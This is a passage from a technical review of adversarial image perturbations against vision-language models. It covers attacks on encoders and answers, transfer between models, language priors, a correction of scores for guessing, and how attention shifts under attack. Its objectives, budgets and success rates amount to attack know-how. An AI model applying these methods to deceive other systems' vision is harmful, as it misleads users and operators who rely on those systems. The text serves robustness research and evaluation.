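With ten random questions the score fell by 33 points. An attacker who knew all 50 test questions and aimed at the answers themselves gained only another 2.4. The number of random questions hardly mattered either. The results varied by about a point from draw to draw, so the table gives no reason to prefer 25 questions to one. Questions that another model had written to suit each image brought the score to 43.26, which is barely an improvement. (Random questions were much less effective when the attack aimed at the answers rather than at the Q-Former, leaving a score of 54.53 even with 25 of them.)

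Zhang and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for why irrelevant questions work. The shared image features may explain this. During the attack the question and the model's weights stay fixed, so δ can change Q(e(x + δ), qᵢ) only by changing e(x + δ). A perturbation that disturbs the output for the question about the bus must therefore disturb the image features, and the Q-Former receives the same disturbed features with every other question.

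That is not quite enough, because a Q-Former could in principle select entirely different features for each question. Each stand-in question would then expose only its own part of the image, so adding more of them should have made the attack considerably stronger, but it did not. InstructBLIP's Q-Former probably extracts much the same content whatever the question, which would mean that the question steers it less than intended. This could be checked without an attack by comparing the Q-Former's outputs for different questions about the same clean image.

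The test used only 32 images, which is a small sample, and photographs with 50 questions each are unusual. Another weakness is that the random questions came from the same collection as the test questions. Ten draws have only about a 1 in 430 chance of including one of the 50 questions written for a given image, but stock wordings such as "What color is" recur throughout the collection, so the test questions were not entirely unlike those used in the attack.

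The team's experiment on VizWiz addresses much of this. VizWiz consists of photographs taken by blind people and the questions they asked about them. Its test-dev portion has 8,000 photographs with one question each. The clean score was 33.08. QAVA, using ten random questions from VQA v2, reduced it to 10.69, and an attack using the user's actual question reduced it to 10.48, so knowing the question made almost no difference here. However, the low clean score leaves less room for a difference to show.

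The damage also extended beyond question answering. Perturbations that the team computed with random VQA questions lowered InstructBLIP's CIDEr score for captions from 160.5 to 16.9 and its accuracy in classifying ImageNet photographs from 81.0% to 34.8%. On OK-VQA, where the questions require outside knowledge, the score fell from 56.9 to 23.85. The large drop in the caption score would be hard to explain if the attack had damaged only what the random questions were about.

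Results on other models also support this view. Across eight versions of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, attacks using ten random questions reduced the VQA score by 37% to 60%. Standard BLIP-2 never passes the question to the Q-Former, so the choice of random questions cannot affect the attack, which targets only the image features shared by all questions. The version with the FlanT5-XXL language model fell from 62.10 to 26.93.

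The Carlini–Wagner version of the attack produced the most extreme result. On InstructBLIP with FlanT5-XL, it lowered the score from 74.54 to 10.62 using ten random questions, and to 9.61 using all 50 test questions. Both scores are far below the question-only baseline of 43.01%, so a model under attack can do much worse than guessing from the wording, and that baseline is evidently not a lower limit for VQA in general. With Vicuna-7B, the same attack lowered the score only to 41.85, although the two models have the same kind of image encoder and Q-Former. The amount of damage seems to depend a good deal on the language model.

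### Attacks without any question

QAVA still needs a question to run the Q-Former, but an attack on the image encoder doesn't, so it is the natural way to test this view on models like LLaVA. Cui and colleagues' label attack, which targeted the image encoder, did far less damage than Bhagwatkar and colleagues' attack on the answers, which lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy on VQA v2 to 33.56% at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

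Better encoder attacks have since closed most of that gap. Mei and colleagues' attack on the patch vectors lowered the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA from 75.6% to 37.6% at 4/255, half the budget. They also ran VT-Attack, an older method that disturbs the individual patch vectors, the relations among them and the set as a whole. It lowered the same model to 21.0%, but took 1,000 rounds instead of 100. The samples differ between the studies, so the exact ranking is uncertain. But the gap evidently came much more from the choice of features than from the attackers not knowing the question.

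VT-Attack was less effective in other tests. LLaVA-13B still scored 55.2% under attack at 2/255, and OpenFlamingo's score fell only from 48.5% to 37.0% at 4/255. Success on one model at one budget doesn't show that encoder attacks always affect the answer.

The effect also depends on the kind of question. On TextVQA, whose questions require reading words in the photograph, the encoder attack by Mei and colleagues removed an average of 75.7% of the score across three models at 4/255, compared with 45.2% on VQA v2. The attack didn't use the questions on either dataset, so the difference must come from what the questions require or from how easily a model can answer them some other way, such as by guessing, which is hard for the name on a shop sign.

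The same team compared their attack on the image encoder with one that targets the answers to VQA v2 questions, testing both on other tasks. The answer attack lowered the OK-VQA score by 29.2%, and the encoder attack lowered it by 62.8%. For captioning, the reductions were 49.4% and 93.9%. When the attacker does not know what the user will ask, damaging the shared image features therefore works much better than targeting the answers to a different set of questions.

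*PA-Attack* (2026) reports a further improvement with another attack on the vision encoder, which reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores by an average of 77.1% at 2/255 and 79% at 4/255. These averages overstate the damage to answers because they combine VQA v2 and TextVQA with captioning, where scores tend to fall the furthest. The small gain from doubling the budget fits Mei and colleagues' finding that the damage from their own attack levels off at around 8/255.

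### Where the damage may stop

All these results assume that the attacker has the victim's encoder. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker only a public CLIP model. To work on another system, the perturbation has to change the features that the victim's encoder computes, and that change has to pass through the alignment module and the language model to affect the answer. The shared-feature argument applies only after the victim's features have changed, and even then it does not guarantee that the answer will change.

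Attacks still depend on the encoder, as they did in 2019. When the team attacked captions on LLaVA, the success rate was 55.4% with perturbations made on CLIP ViT-L/14, the type of encoder LLaVA uses. It was 36.6% with a smaller CLIP and 19.6% with DINOv2, an encoder trained without text. Encoders trained on attacked images to make them robust are an exception. Mei and colleagues found that perturbations made on one such encoder, FARE, cut the caption score of LLaVA with ordinary CLIP from 115.5 to 38.7, while perturbations made on ordinary CLIP had almost no effect on LLaVA with FARE. Their explanation is that only large changes in meaning mislead a robust encoder, and such changes also affect other encoders.

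*Grounding-Driven Attack* reports VQA results on 1,000 TextVQA samples, with perturbations generated from CLIP at 8/255. The results are best read as error rates, since the models also make errors on the unaltered images. The error rate rose from 8.0% to 56.2% for Kimi-VL, which has a different encoder, and from 19.4% to 43.0% for GPT-4o.

But all eight attacks that the team compared raised Kimi-VL's error rate to between 51.0% and 56.2%, including two that spoiled fewer than a fifth of its captions. Since strong and weak attacks did similar damage, the attacks themselves were probably not the main cause. Any loss of sharpness, for example from shrinking the photographs to the size that CLIP accepts, would make small print unreadable. Testing unattacked images that had gone through the same processing would show how much of the rise came from the perturbations. Without that comparison, the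 figures are weak evidence that encoder damage transfers from one model to another and affects the answers.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues also give a reason why damage might not reach the answer. They compared the fifth of image patches most important to CLIP ViT-L/14 with the fifth that LLaVA attends to most when it generates text. The overlap, measured as the patches in both sets divided by the patches in either, was 0.112, compared with about 0.111 expected for two random selections. An attack that targets the patches most important to the encoder may therefore concentrate much of its perturbation on patches that the language model hardly uses. This favors the confinement view a little, although attention maps are only a rough guide to what an answer depends on. The argument applies less to attacks that disturb every patch.

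Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, go further and argue that the language model determines whether the damage affects the output. They altered 200 photographs at 16/255 to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B produce the caption "A coconut." To track the word "coconut" through the model, they converted its internal vectors at each layer into a ranking of its 152,064 vocabulary entries. Where the image features enter the language model, the attack had moved "coconut" up by 5,724 places on the photographs where it eventually succeeded and by 3,619 on a sample of those where it failed. By the last layer, the word was still 3,754 places higher than for the clean image where the attack succeeded, but 1,580 places lower where it failed. They conclude that the attack disrupts the encoder on every image and that the language model then amplifies or suppresses the damage.

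If that is right, it limits the shared-feature view, because the altered features would reach h and h would correct for them. But the evidence is shaky. The team classed a photograph as resistant when the part of the attack aimed at the encoder had failed to reach a low loss, so the grouping already depended on the encoder's response. It is even stranger that, once the model had produced "A", the rank of "coconut" was exactly 3,488 for all 200 photographs, altered or not. Arokiaraj and colleagues take this for a constant of the architecture. But a photograph would normally have at least some influence on the ranking of the next word, so an identical rank for every photograph looks more like the result of a calculation that the image did not reach.

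The experiment also tests for only one chosen word, and an attack can fail to produce that word yet still stop the model from recognizing the original image. Zini and colleagues made the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL give a chosen description in only 9.2% of cases at a budget of 0.05, slightly below 16/255. At the same budget, their untargeted attack destroyed the correct description in 93.7% of cases.

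## The view that surviving answers come from the question, not the image

The third view is that many correct answers under attack never depended on the image, whereas the first two views assume that they did. Most bananas in photographs are yellow, so a model that has learned this can give the right color for a banana it can't detect. Its correct answer is then no evidence that any information from the image survived the attack.

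The questions that Chaturvedi and Garain discarded from their copying test give a rough idea of how common such answers are. N2NMN answered 1,707 of the 5,208, or 33%, the same way for a plain black image as for the real photograph. With the tray of food instead of the black image, 1,713 answers matched. An attacker who replaced every photograph with a black rectangle would therefore leave a third of N2NMN's answers unchanged, and counting those answers would make the model seem somewhat robust. Some of the matches must be coincidences, since unrelated yes-or-no answers often agree, but coincidences also make a model look robust in an attack experiment.

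### When the text is enough

The clearest sign of this in the attack literature comes from ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions that often include explanatory text. When Cui and colleagues ran their strong APGD attack on its pictures, CLIP's accuracy at matching them to captions fell from 42.83% to 0.06%, but LLaVA's accuracy on the questions fell only from 71.59% to 68.22%, and BLIP-2's from 74.71% to 72.88%. The largest loss among the three question-answering models was less than 12 points, for BLIP-2 under strong PGD.

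For the reasons given earlier, the encoder's 0.06% is a poor measure of how much information the attack destroyed, and a comparison with VQA v2 is more useful. The strong APGD attack lowered LLaVA's score by 34 points on VQA v2 but by only 3 on ScienceQA. The attacks had slightly different targets (a label for VQA v2, a caption for ScienceQA), but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Cui and colleagues remark that the text of ScienceQA questions is often enough to find the answer. Running the models on the text alone would show how much of the 68.22% the text accounts for.

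The same team also tested an extreme case by adding text to a task that normally has none. They asked each model to name the main object in an attacked photograph, and included in the prompt a one-sentence description of the correct kind of object. With the description, BLIP-2 was right for 97.67% of the unaltered photographs, 87.29% of those attacked at 8/255, and 98.43% of those under the strong attack. Without it, BLIP-2 was right for only 2.37% under the strong attack. BLIP-2 with the description was therefore slightly more accurate under the strong attack than on unaltered photographs, presumably because, as the team conjectured, the image had become so useless that the model relied on the description alone. LLaVA's accuracy with the description instead fell from 93.74% to 37.65%, which suggests that the damaged image still influenced its answers and made them worse.

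### How the prior obstructs an attacker

A language prior can also hinder an attacker who wants one particular answer. Xu and colleagues took 100 questions of five kinds, beginning "What color", "What animal", "Is", "How many" and "Where", and gave each a target answer suited to one of the other kinds, such as a color for a "How many" question. Over five photographs, their attack succeeded only 7.8% of the time against MCB and 4.6% against N2NMN. When the target was a plausible answer to the question but wrong for the photograph, the same attack succeeded in all 100 hand-picked cases on both models.

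The model can still answer incorrectly when an attack of this kind fails. In one case the question was "What animal is next to the man?" and the target was "partly". MCB never output "partly", but its top answer was "yes", with a probability of 4.2%, just ahead of "middle". The prior restricted which wrong answer the attacker could get but did little to preserve the right one, so an untargeted attacker would count this as a success.

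Some target answers fail even though they suit the question. Xu and colleagues tried ten question-answer pairs on each of 5,000 photographs. For each model, the attack succeeded on every photograph with nine of the pairs and on none with the tenth. It could not make MCB answer "playing wii" when asked why a girl was standing in the middle of a room with an object in each hand, or make N2NMN answer "japan" to "Who manufactured this plane?" Both pairs were among the five that the team had picked for being rare in the dataset. Since the choice of photograph made no difference, the failures must come from how each model processes the question and its possible answers. The general failure rate is probably lower than one in ten, because the attack succeeded 94% to 96% of the time in a larger test with 6,000 pairs and five photographs.

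To see whether frequent answers make easier targets, the team asked both models "What sport is this?" about 5,000 photographs and counted the answers. They then attacked a single photograph, using each of those answers in turn as the target. Every answer that a model had given at least once also worked as a target, and the more frequent ones tended to reach a higher probability. N2NMN gave fewer different answers than MCB, which left an attacker fewer usable targets. The pattern may not be general, since the team tested only one question and one photograph. But it fits their explanation that N2NMN was slightly harder to attack because its answers depend more on the question and less on the image, which is hardly a strength in a model meant to answer questions about images.

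The prior has a different effect on untargeted attacks. Suppose an attack destroys the evidence of a banana's color and the model falls back on "yellow". The model will be wrong if the banana is green and right if it is yellow. Whether an answer survives can therefore depend on how typical the picture is, even when the attack damages both pictures equally.

### Correcting a score for guessing

If guesses inflate the score under attack, one can try to subtract them. Let C be the score on clean images, A the score under attack, and G the question-only baseline. Suppose that the attack removes all useful image information for a fraction λ of the questions, and that the model then guesses as well as it would without an image. Suppose also that the attack leaves the other questions untouched, and that the affected ones are a fair sample of the whole. Then

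A = (1 − λ) · C + λ · G,

and solving for λ gives

λ = (C − A) / (C − G).

The numerator is the accuracy the attack removed, and the denominator is the accuracy the image had contributed, so the ratio is the share of image-based accuracy lost.

Zhang and colleagues broke down their QAVA results by type of answer, which makes it possible to try this out. Under the attack with ten random questions at 8/255, InstructBLIP's score on yes-or-no questions fell from 94.29 to 73.83. That looks like a loss of 22%. If a guess is worth 50, as for a coin flip, the corrected loss is

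(94.29 − 73.83) / (94.29 − 50) = 20.46 / 44.29 ≈ 46%.

But a baseline of 50 is too low for VQA v2. Goyal and colleagues report that always answering "yes" scores 61.20 on the yes-or-no questions in one of its test sets. Even a coin flip would score above 50, because the scoring can give both answers full credit when the annotators disagree. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) provides a better baseline. It reports that a network given only the question scored 67.95 on yes-or-no questions in the validation set from which Zhang and colleagues drew their data. With that baseline, the loss becomes 20.46 / 26.34, or 78%. Depending on the baseline, the same 20-point fall can count as a fifth, nearly half or more than three-quarters of what the model had to lose.

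The table uses the published baselines for all three types of answer. "Other" covers answers that aren't yes, no or a number, such as colors, rooms and animals.

| Answer type | Clean | Question-only baseline | Under attack | Loss, uncorrected | Loss, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 94.29 | 67.95 | 73.83 | 22% | 78% |
| Number | 69.68 | 30.97 | 43.25 | 38% | 68% |
| Other | 66.98 | 27.20 | 22.11 | 67% | 113% |

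Before the correction, "other" questions appear to lose three times as much as yes-or-no questions. Afterwards the ratio is about one and a half, and yes-or-no questions have lost a larger share than counting questions. This weakens Cui and colleagues' argument for confinement, which they based on the heavier losses of "what" questions. Their attack and model were different, so the percentages here do not apply to their results, but guessing could account for a good part of the gap they found.

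### Where the correction goes wrong

The calculated loss is 113% because the attacked InstructBLIP scored 22.11 on "other" questions, below the 27.20 of a network that never received an image. The formula assumes that an attack removes the information in the image, but an attack can also introduce false information. If the damaged features resemble those of a cat, the model may answer "cat" when a guess based on the question's wording would be right more often. A value above 100% suggests that this is happening, or that the baseline is too high for the model in question.

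An average over answer types can also obscure misleading answers. Under attack, InstructBLIP scored about six points above the question-only baseline on yes-or-no questions and five points below it on "other" questions. The closeness of its overall score (44.85) to the baseline's (43.01) is therefore largely a coincidence, and weak evidence that the attack reduced the model to guessing.

The results at other budgets show the same split. The score on "other" questions was already down to 27.57, about the question-only level, at 4/255, and it was 16.02 at 16/255. The yes-or-no score reached the question-only level only at 16/255, where it was 67.67. This is not a general floor, although the strongest Carlini–Wagner setting gave a similar 67.22. BLIP-2 with the OPT-6.7B language model scored only 15.25 overall when Zhang and colleagues aimed the attack at its answers. About two-fifths of their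 questions are yes-or-no questions, so even if that model got everything else wrong, its score on them could not have been above about 39. Random yes-or-no answers would score higher, so the model was either systematically wrong on these questions or no longer answering them with yes or no.

The result is also sensitive to the baseline. The corrected loss on yes-or-no questions is 78% if InstructBLIP could score 67.95 without the image, but it would be 65% if that score were five points lower and 96% if it were five points higher. An error of that size is quite possible because the baseline comes from a much older and simpler network tested on the whole validation set, while the attack used only 32 images.

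A baseline depends on the model's training as well as the questions, so a baseline measured on one model can be badly wrong for another trained differently, even on identical questions. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* shows this by rearranging VQA v2 so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. "White" might be the usual answer to "What color" in training, for example, but not in the test. On the rearranged data, the question-only network's overall score fell from 43.01 to 15.95. It scored 35.09 on yes-or-no questions, worse than a coin flip, because the answer patterns it had learned no longer held. Models that received the image also scored lower, with MCB falling from 59.71 to 36.33.

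The correction uses a single average baseline for all questions, which is also a problem if the confinement view is right. An attack would then mainly harm questions about the attacked object, and these may be easier or harder to guess than the rest.

### How much current models can answer without the image

Newer models contain much larger language models, which can answer more questions without the image. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models from different companies only the text of questions from 18 benchmarks. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions. The team then discarded 9,465 of the 23,250 questions, or 40.7%, because the models could answer them too often from the text alone.

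Answers that don't depend on the image can come from patterns in a benchmark's answers or from general knowledge. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separate the two by experiment in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They trained a text-only language model on part of a benchmark's questions and answers, then tested it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, which asks about distances, sizes and numbers of objects in videos of rooms, this raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7. The model had learned patterns in the answers, such as that more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". On MMMU the same training made almost no difference, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, presumably from general knowledge.

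General knowledge matters more for comparisons over time because it grows with the language model. Brown and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision's MMMU score improved more from using a larger language model than from receiving the images. A developer could therefore use a larger language model to make a system look more robust to image attacks on such a benchmark, without making its image encoder any less fragile.

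In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six benchmarks. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. On such benchmarks, an attack that only blinded a model completely would therefore lower its score by just 20% to 30%. These figures include lucky guesses, which are common when a question has few possible answers (one of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans). Lucky guesses should count when judging an attack, because they survive it as easily as informed ones.

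Medical questions seem especially easy to answer from the text alone. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only medical model scored 55.3% on a pooled set of questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions and answers from another chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on the held-out test. High scores on attacked X-rays would therefore be weak evidence that a model could still read them.

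Benchmark designers can write questions that avoid the problem. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) presents a benchmark on which six open models scored about 1% to 9% without the image. On such questions, the correction hardly changes the results, and answers that survive an attack are good evidence that image information survived too.

Most benchmarks still need a baseline, and removing the image may not give the right one. Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, and it did worse than when they asked the same questions without mentioning the missing image. The second test is closer to an attack, in which nobody tells the model that anything is wrong. A missing image can also lower a model's accuracy. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compared LLaVA with Vicuna, the language model inside it, on general multiple-choice tests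 that involve no pictures, and LLaVA did consistently worse. A no-image score may therefore underestimate what a model can get from the question, which would make the corrected loss too small. An unrelated photograph, like the tray of food, gives the model the kind of input it usually receives, although its content may suggest wrong answers.

VQA v2 offers a way to avoid baselines. It pairs many questions with two similar photographs that have different answers, so a model that uses only the question will give the same answer for both and get at most one right. One attention model that Goyal and colleagues trained on the balanced data had an accuracy of 54.57%, but it got both photographs right in only 17.7% of pairs and gave identical answers in 49.4%. An attacker could perturb both photographs and count the pairs for which the model still gets both answers right. The attack studies described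 so far instead report average scores, which include correct guesses made from the question alone.

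## Whether attention withstands an attack when the question is fixed

Attention might preserve an answer that depends on the image, which guessing from the question cannot do. If a model gives most of its attention weight to a road sign when asked about the sign, perturbing the trees behind it should do little harm. The hardest test of this protection is an attacker who knows the question and can target the sign, the trees and the attention weights at once.

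### A worked example

Suppose that a model divides a photograph into three regions and, for the question "What does this sign mean?", gives them attention scores of 2, 0 and 0. The softmax function turns the scores sᵢ into weights aᵢ that add up to 1:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. For simplicity, let each region's feature vᵢ be a single number, positive if it supports the right answer and negative if it supports a wrong one. Region 1 contains the sign and has a feature of 1, while the other two have 0. The model answers correctly as long as the weighted sum Σ aᵢ vᵢ is above zero.

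| What the attacker changes | Weights | Features | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.79 |
| Region 3's feature | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.68 |
| Every feature, by −1 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 0, −1, −1 | −0.21 |
| Region 3's score, from 0 to 3 | 0.26, 0.04, 0.71 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.26 |
| Region 3's score and feature | 0.26, 0.04, 0.71 | 1, 0, −1 | −0.45 |

Attention protects the answer well if the attacker corrupts only region 3, because that region has little weight. It gives no protection if the attacker lowers every feature by the same amount, because the weights add up to 1 and the weighted sum falls by that amount however the model distributes them. In the last row, the attacker leaves the sign's score and feature unchanged, but the answer becomes wrong because region 3 now supports a wrong answer and has most of the weight.

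For small changes, the two effects simply add up:

change in the sum ≈ Σ aᵢ Δvᵢ + Σ vᵢ Δaᵢ.

The first term is the change in each region's features, and the second is the change in the attention weights. An attacker who runs PGD through the whole model can exploit both, since the gradient includes them. Softmax also makes the weights easy to change once the scores change, because adding 3 to one score multiplies its weight relative to any other by exp(3), or about 20. The example doesn't show how easily an attacker can find pixels that produce the scores and features he wants.

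### The first attack on models with attention

Xu and colleagues tested whether attention withstands a fixed-question attack on MCB and N2NMN, which both weight image regions according to the question. At the time, it seemed possible that this weighting would help, because other researchers had just found that adversarial images made for classifiers failed against object detectors, which also locate objects before classifying them.

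Their attack looks for an altered image that makes the model give a chosen answer t to a known question. Let p be the answer that the model currently gives, L(a) the loss for an answer a (minus the logarithm of its probability), and d the root-mean-square change to the pixels. The attack minimizes

L(t) + λ₁ · [p ≠ t] · (τ − L(p)) + λ₂ · max(0, d − B + κ),

where [p ≠ t] is 1 while the model still gives some other answer and 0 once it gives the target.

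- L(t) falls as the target answer becomes more probable.
- The part with λ₁ pushes down the probability of whatever answer is currently in the way. The constant τ only keeps it from going below zero.
- The part with λ₂ is a penalty for distance. It is zero until the change comes within a small margin κ of the bound B (20 levels).

The penalty can enforce the bound because the original photograph is a candidate. Its distance is zero, so its total is at most L(t) + λ₁τ, with L(t) measured on the photograph. Any image beyond the bound has a penalty of more than λ₂κ, so if λ₂κ is larger than the photograph's total, no such image can be the minimum. The Carlini–Wagner attack keeps rewarding smaller perturbations, but Xu and colleagues gave no further reward once the perturbation was inside the bound, which left the search free to make the target answer more probable.

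The search starts from random noise and runs for at most 1,000 steps, stopping early if the model gives the target answer after step 50. The average change was below 10 levels, half of what the bound allows.

The team tried the attack on three sets of triples, each consisting of a photograph, a question and a target answer.

| Test set | Triples | Success on MCB | Success on N2NMN |
|---|---|---|---|
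| Hand-picked | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 6,000 question-answer pairs on 5 photographs | 30,000 | 94.7% to 95.2% | 94.3% to 96.2% |
| 10 question-answer pairs on 5,000 photographs | 50,000 | 90% | 90% |

The ranges in the second row cover the five photographs, and the figure in the third row is 90% because one pair in ten failed on every photograph.

The hand-picked set is small but provides the most convincing evidence. Both models had answered all 100 questions correctly before the attack, so each success changed a right answer to a wrong one. The target answer nearly always reached a probability above 0.7. The Carlini–Wagner attack also succeeded in all 100 cases, though with lower probabilities, so the result did not depend on the new objective.

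The larger sets are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues paired questions with photographs at random, so many of the questions make no sense for the picture, and the target could be the answer that the model already gave. One of the ten pairs listed in their supplement is "Is it raining?" with the target "no", which is presumably what both models would say about most photographs. The true rate could therefore be somewhat lower than 95%, but it could also be somewhat higher, because they counted an attack as a failure if the model answered "left" when the target was "to left". Attacks mostly fail when the target doesn't suit the question, but this is due to the language prior, not attention.

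### What happened to the attention maps

The team mapped the attention weights before and after the attack for three of the hand-picked photographs. In one, both models originally gave most of the weight to a stop sign and answered correctly. After the attack, both concentrated on a street sign and reported a one-way sign. Xu and colleagues suggest this happened because street signs and one-way signs are both long metal rectangles. In another photograph, the weight moved from rail tracks to windows that resemble those of a bus.

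These cases look like the last row of the worked example, where a misleading region takes most of the weight. But the team calls this part qualitative, and three photographs are too few to show how often attention moves or how far. The maps also don't establish that the move caused the wrong answer, because the attack changed the features as well. One could separate the two effects by running the model on the attacked features with the weights from the clean photograph, and then on the clean features with the weights from the attacked one.

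An attack can also succeed without moving the model's focus, because finding the right region is of little use if its features are wrong. In the same paper, Xu and colleagues attacked DenseCap, a captioning model that picks out regions of a photograph and then describes each one. They designed the attack to change the descriptions while leaving the regions where they were. In one attacked photograph, DenseCap still located the plates correctly but described them all as "a window on a building". Across 5,000 combinations of photograph and target caption, at least one of the model's top five captions came close to the target in 99.65% of cases.

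N2NMN assembles a different network for each question, but this hardly made it more resistant than MCB. On the set of 30,000 triples, the attack succeeded slightly more often against N2NMN, at 95.3% on average against 94.9% for MCB. The only sign of resistance is that the target answers reached lower probabilities on N2NMN. This difference may come from N2NMN's stronger language prior rather than its modules, or from MCB's training on an additional dataset.

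The team also tested each model on images made to fool the other. Of the 100 hand-picked images made to fool MCB, 79 also produced the target answer on N2NMN, and 60 of 100 made to fool N2NMN did the same on MCB. The two models weight the image in different ways, but both get their image features from the same network, ResNet-152. Much of the damage was therefore probably to those features, and an attacker did not need to exploit the details of either attention mechanism.

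### Attention as a guide for the attacker

If attention shows which regions matter for a question, an attacker can use it to decide where to put the noise. In *Attend and Attack* (2018), Sharma, Kalra and colleagues did this against a VQA model called Show, Ask, Attend and Answer. They trained a second network to produce the perturbation directly, without a new search for each image. The network takes the VQA model's image features, after the model has weighted them for the question, and outputs a noise pattern the size of the image. In their example, the noise falls mainly on the regions the model was using, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack spreads it over the whole image.

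The attack lowered the model's accuracy from 61.1% to 33.4%, a fall of 27.7 points. Four standard attacks lowered it by 12.1 to 20.3 points, even though they added at least 40 times as much noise by mean squared change, which suggests that the team had not tuned them well. The 61.1% may also be too high. When the accuracies for each question type are weighted to match the overall scores under all five attacks, they give an accuracy of about 53% on unaltered images. The real fall may therefore be nearer 20 points, which would still be the largest of the five.

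The attack's advantage was also uneven. Accuracy fell from 62.3% to 12.8% on color questions and from 66.8% to 37.0% on yes-or-no questions, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. On counting questions it fell only from 31.7% to 30.9%, and a plain iterative gradient attack reduced it more. One possible reason is that an object's color depends on one place in the image, which attention can locate, while a count depends on several. Sharma and colleagues also report that attacks that distort the attention map typically succeed, but they illustrate this with only one photograph.

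*VQAttack* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2024) took on a harder problem, in which the attacker knows the question but has no access to the model that will answer it. The team computed perturbations on publicly available pretrained models and tested them on models that developers had fine-tuned for VQA. The image part of the attack pushes the features away from their clean values in every layer of the image encoder and of the multimodal encoder, which processes image and question together. It also lowers the probability that the pretrained model correctly fills in an answer missing from a sentence. To make that sentence, the team has ChatGPT merge the question and its answer, then blanks out the answer.

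Yin and colleagues found that attacking both the image encoder and the multimodal encoder was considerably more successful than attacking the image encoder alone, though they compared the two on only one pair of models. If mixing the question with the image were a defense, attacking the encoder that mixes them should not have helped so much. Their full method also replaces words in the question with synonyms, so its success rates on VQA v2, which reach 61% between different models, don't measure the image attack alone. SSP, an older attack that changes only the image, succeeded in 8% to 38% of cases between different models, and in 42% to 61% when the attacker had the pretrained version of the model under attack.

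### How attention moves in newer models

MCB computes its attention map of the image in one step, but a current vision-language model computes attention many times. In the version of InstructBLIP built on Vicuna-7B, the language model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and every head has its own attention weights. An attack might well change the weights in some heads and not in others, so a few heat maps are an even poorer guide to whether attention withstands the attack than they were in 2017.

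In *PIP*, an early study by the team that later built QAVA, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) asked InstructBLIP an irrelevant question, "Is there a clock?", about clean images and images attacked with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They recorded how much weight the first word of its reply gave to each of the 32 image vectors. Using only these weights, a linear classifier distinguished clean from attacked images 97.75% of the time when the attack targeted the model's answers. It was still right 95% of the time when the attack targeted the image encoder, although the team had trained it only on attacks of the other type. So the attacks change attention in a regular way. But the 32 vectors are outputs of the Q-Former and do not correspond to places in the picture, so the result can't show whether the model attended to the wrong object.

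Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, directly measured where attention falls. They used 1,000 pairs of a photograph and a false description, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which in their setup divides a picture into 576 patches. In each photograph they altered only the 10% of patches that received the most attention, changing pixel values by up to 16/255. The table gives the average attention weight per patch and each group's share of the total, calculated from that average.

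| Patches | Weight before | Weight after | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-attended tenth | 0.00684 | 0.00345 | 39% → 20% |
| Next tenth | 0.00174 | 0.00249 | 10% → 14% |
| Remaining 80% | 0.00111 | 0.00142 | 51% → 65% |

The attack halved the weight on the part of the picture that the model had relied on most, although its objective does not include attention. Softmax roughly explains where the weight went. The next tenth of patches gained 43% and the rest 27%, whereas all of them would have gained about 32% if only the attacked patches' scores had changed. Weight moves the same way in the worked example if the attacker lowers region 1's score instead of raising region 3's. Lowering it from 2 to 0 gives each region a third of the weight.

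These measurements are good, but they don't quite test whether attention withstands an attack when the question is fixed. The team prompted the model to describe the image, so no specific question directed its attention. The weights also come from a single layer, which the team had picked because attention there best predicted how sensitive a region was to attack. Repeating the measurements with VQA questions would be straightforward.

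Kwak and colleagues also tested whether an attack works better when it concentrates on the regions that get the most attention, the idea behind *Attend and Attack*. The gain was small. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack produced the false description in 51.8% of cases when it targeted high-attention regions, 47.2% when it chose regions at random, and 46.2% when it targeted those with the least attention. Regions that get little attention are evidently still vulnerable. The difference might be larger in a stricter test, since the attacked area grows in stages and all three versions could cover much of the picture.

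An attacker can also draw attention toward a region, as in the worked example. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) shows this in OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. When the researchers placed an optimized pattern in a small area of the image, attention from the instruction's words went disproportionately to that area and largely bypassed the robot arm and the relevant objects. Random noise changed attention little. This evidence is visual, like the maps of the stop sign.

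Two studies that intervened on attention suggest that the shift in attention helps cause the errors. *VIP* (2025) describes an attack on InstructBLIP, BLIP-2 and LLaVA that has separate terms for the attention weights and for the value vectors they multiply. The attack became weaker when the researchers removed the attention term. In *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) trained CLIP to keep its attention on an attacked image close to the original model's attention on the clean one. This improved accuracy under attack by 9.58% over the best earlier method, across 16 datasets. Neither study tested whether holding attention fixed would keep a VQA model's answers correct under attack, and CLIP doesn't answer questions.

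### Known questions in current models

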